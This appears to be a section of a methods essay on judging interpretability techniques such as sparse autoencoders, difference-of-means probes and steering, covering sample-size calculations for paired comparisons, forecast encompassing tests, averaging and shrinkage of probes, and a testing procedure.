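### How many concepts are enough?

Leads without error bars are hard to interpret, and a tie may only mean that the test was too small. The best design is a paired one, which runs both methods on the same concepts and takes the difference in score for each concept. Pairing removes the variation that arises because some concepts are harder than others. If the differences have a standard deviation $s$, their average over $n$ concepts has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

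$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

concepts.

The earlier example, in which a fifth of the method's replies score 1.2, gives a rough idea of $s$. The standard deviation is 0.48 for a single reply, 0.21 for the average of five, and 0.30 for the difference between the averages of two such methods. These figures include only chance, and real variation between concepts would make $s$ larger.

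| True lead | Concepts needed if $s = 0.3$ | Concepts needed if $s = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18 | 71 |
| 0.10 | 71 | 283 |
| 0.05 | 283 | 1,130 |
| 0.02 | 1,770 | 7,070 |

With $s = 0.3$, a test on 50 concepts can detect a lead of about 0.12. Xenos and colleagues used 50 concepts, and their method led the ordinary difference of means by at least 0.36. In AxBench, the difference of means led the SAE by only 0.018 at layer 31 of the larger model. Confirming that lead would take about 2,200 concepts, but AxBench has 500 per layer. The steering network of Jin and colleagues led prompting by 0.022 on the same model. Confirming that lead would take about 1,500 concepts, and they had 100.

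Running more instructions per concept reduces the part of $s$ that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from real variation between concepts. Testing more concepts reduces the effect of both, so an experimenter with a fixed number of replies should spread them over as many concepts as possible. In AxBench, the five replies for one concept share the same vector and strength, so the 2,500 replies per layer are not 2,500 independent observations.

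Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. If the measured lead is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.04, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.09, which includes differences that might matter a lot. To claim a tie, researchers should first say how large a difference would matter and then show that the interval excludes differences of that size or larger. Newbold's objection to the M-competitions also applies to these intervals. The labels on Neuronpedia are not a random sample of the concepts people care about, so the intervals are informative only about concepts similar to the labeled ones.

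### Does the new score add anything?

A new probe can perform worse than an old one and still be useful if it catches examples the old one misses. The quiver test is poor at detecting this because it always picks one probe or the other. Forecasters have a better tool, the encompassing test, which Billakanti and Shin trace to Granger and Newbold in 1973. Forecast A encompasses forecast B if B contains no useful information that A lacks. The best combination of the two then gives B a weight of zero (*Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, 2023).

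To run the test, one regresses the outcome $y$ on both forecasts,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_A f_A + \beta_B f_B + \text{error}$$

and checks whether $\beta_B$ could be zero. The version in *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) also checks whether $\beta_A$ could be one. The more common alternative is a test of equal accuracy, which compares average errors. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, notes that encompassing tests need a few more assumptions but may be preferable in some settings. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018) gives a reason to prefer them, which is that a forecast with larger errors can still contain useful information of its own. A comparison of average errors would miss that.

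For a yes-or-no label, logistic regression takes the place of ordinary regression. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two probes, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{concept})}{1 - P(\text{concept})} = \beta_0 + \beta_A s_A + \beta_B s_B$$

Suppose the old probe is a difference of means and the new one is an SAE probe. We rescale both scores to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The average scores of the two classes are then 1.5 apart for the old probe and 1.2 apart for the new one, which gives AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.80. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of $r$ within each class, the formula for LDA gives the weights:

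$$\beta_A = \frac{1.5 - 1.2\,r}{1 - r^2} \qquad \beta_B = \frac{1.2 - 1.5\,r}{1 - r^2}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Weight on old probe | Weight on new probe | AUROC with these weights | AUROC of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.843 |

The new probe adds nothing when the correlation is 0.8, a little when it is 0.5, and a lot when it is 0. The probe's AUROC by itself is 0.80 in all three cases, so a reader couldn't tell from a table of AUROCs which case applied.

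The regression needs labelled examples that neither probe saw in training. Otherwise it will give too much weight to the probe that fits its training labels more closely, often the more flexible one. If the two scores are almost perfectly correlated, the data can't determine the separate weights, but then there is little reason to use both probes.

Billakanti and Shin ran a similar regression on their recession forecasts. Three months ahead, their own forecast had a weight of 0.59, and the boosted-tree forecast had a weight of 0.03, not significantly different from zero. Twelve months ahead, the weights were 0.35 and 0.08, and the weight on the trees was just short of significant ($p = 0.07$). The 35 years contain only four recessions, so the test could easily have missed a modest contribution from the trees.

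### Averaging and shrinking

If each probe adds something to the other, the two can be combined. The simplest way is to rescale their scores and average them, which requires no weights to be estimated. In the example, the plain average gets nearly all of the available gain over the old probe at a correlation of 0 and about two thirds of it at 0.5, but does slightly worse than the old probe alone at 0.8. When both probes are linear, their average is also a linear probe, so it takes no extra computation to run.

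Averaging works badly when many of the signals being averaged are poor. Billakanti and Shin tried a simple average of all their warning signals, which in effect counts how many indicators look weak. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.09 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the average scored 0.54 three months ahead, while a regression with fitted weights scored 0.72. Twelve months ahead, the average scored 0.19 and the regression scored 0.40.

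Shrinking towards the difference of means is a good alternative when the new method is a linear probe with many fitted numbers. After rescaling both directions to length 1, one uses

$$w = (1-k)\,w_{\text{DoM}} + k\,w_{\text{new}}$$

and picks $k$ on validation data. At $k = 0$ this is the simple method, so a researcher risks little by trying it. As with forecast weights, the best $k$ should rise with the number of labelled examples. It will probably be lower for steering than for detection, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than those that detected best.

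### A testing procedure

1. Decide on the main score and the smallest lead that would matter, and calculate how many concepts are needed to detect it.
2. Set aside the test data before fitting anything. Keep near-copies of a text on the same side of the split.
3. Include a prompt, a difference of means, a penalised logistic regression and, for detection, a word counter. Allow every method the same number of settings, the same layers and the same choice of tokens.
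4. Choose all settings on validation data.
5. Run a control that preserves the most likely surface cue, and a version of the new method with its learned parts randomised.
6. Score each method once on the test data. Report the paired difference with an interval, and repeat the training from several random seeds.
7. Run the encompassing regression on fresh examples. If both methods have clear weights, try an average.
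8. Repeat the comparison on data from another source without retuning.

Training the new method several times usually takes the most compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so three random baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours.

### Methods meant for understanding

Researchers who use SAEs to study how a model works may object that scores like these undervalue SAEs. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post imagined having a perfect SAE for every part of a model. People could then trace most of what the model computes, which would be extremely valuable, but the SAEs might still do worse than logistic regression at probing. An encompassing test would have the same limitation, because it also starts from a concept someone has already named.

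Subhash and Josh accept that many scientific advances took years to become useful, but they still think practical tasks are the main way to find out whether a technique works. Another commenter suggested looking for tasks that become possible only once someone has traced the model's computations. A method for understanding models should therefore be tested on a task that requires understanding them. Korznikov and colleagues add that people label and steer with individual SAE latents, so it is fair to test whether individual latents mean anything.

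Researchers can test a method directly on artificial data, because they know the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three features despite reasonably good reconstruction. But on Gemma's activations, partly random versions of TopK again scored close to the trained one, so success on artificial data doesn't guarantee an advantage over a simple baseline on real activations. In a real model, researchers can plant a flaw and compare how often and how quickly people find it with the new method and with a simple one.
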